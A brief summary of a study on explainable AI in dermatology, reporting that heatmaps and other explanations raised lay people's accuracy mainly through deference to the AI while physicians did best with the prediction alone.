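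*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that included ordinary heatmaps. In one, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of moles showed cancer. In the other, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions. Participants saw either the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

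According to the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, all the explanations made lay people more accurate, largely because lay people deferred to the AI. Deferring helps only when the AI is right, and it doesn't require a better understanding of the model. Clinicians resisted wrong advice more often and did best with the prediction alone. People also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. The results suggest that having users commit to a diagnosis before the system shows them anything could reduce this reliance.
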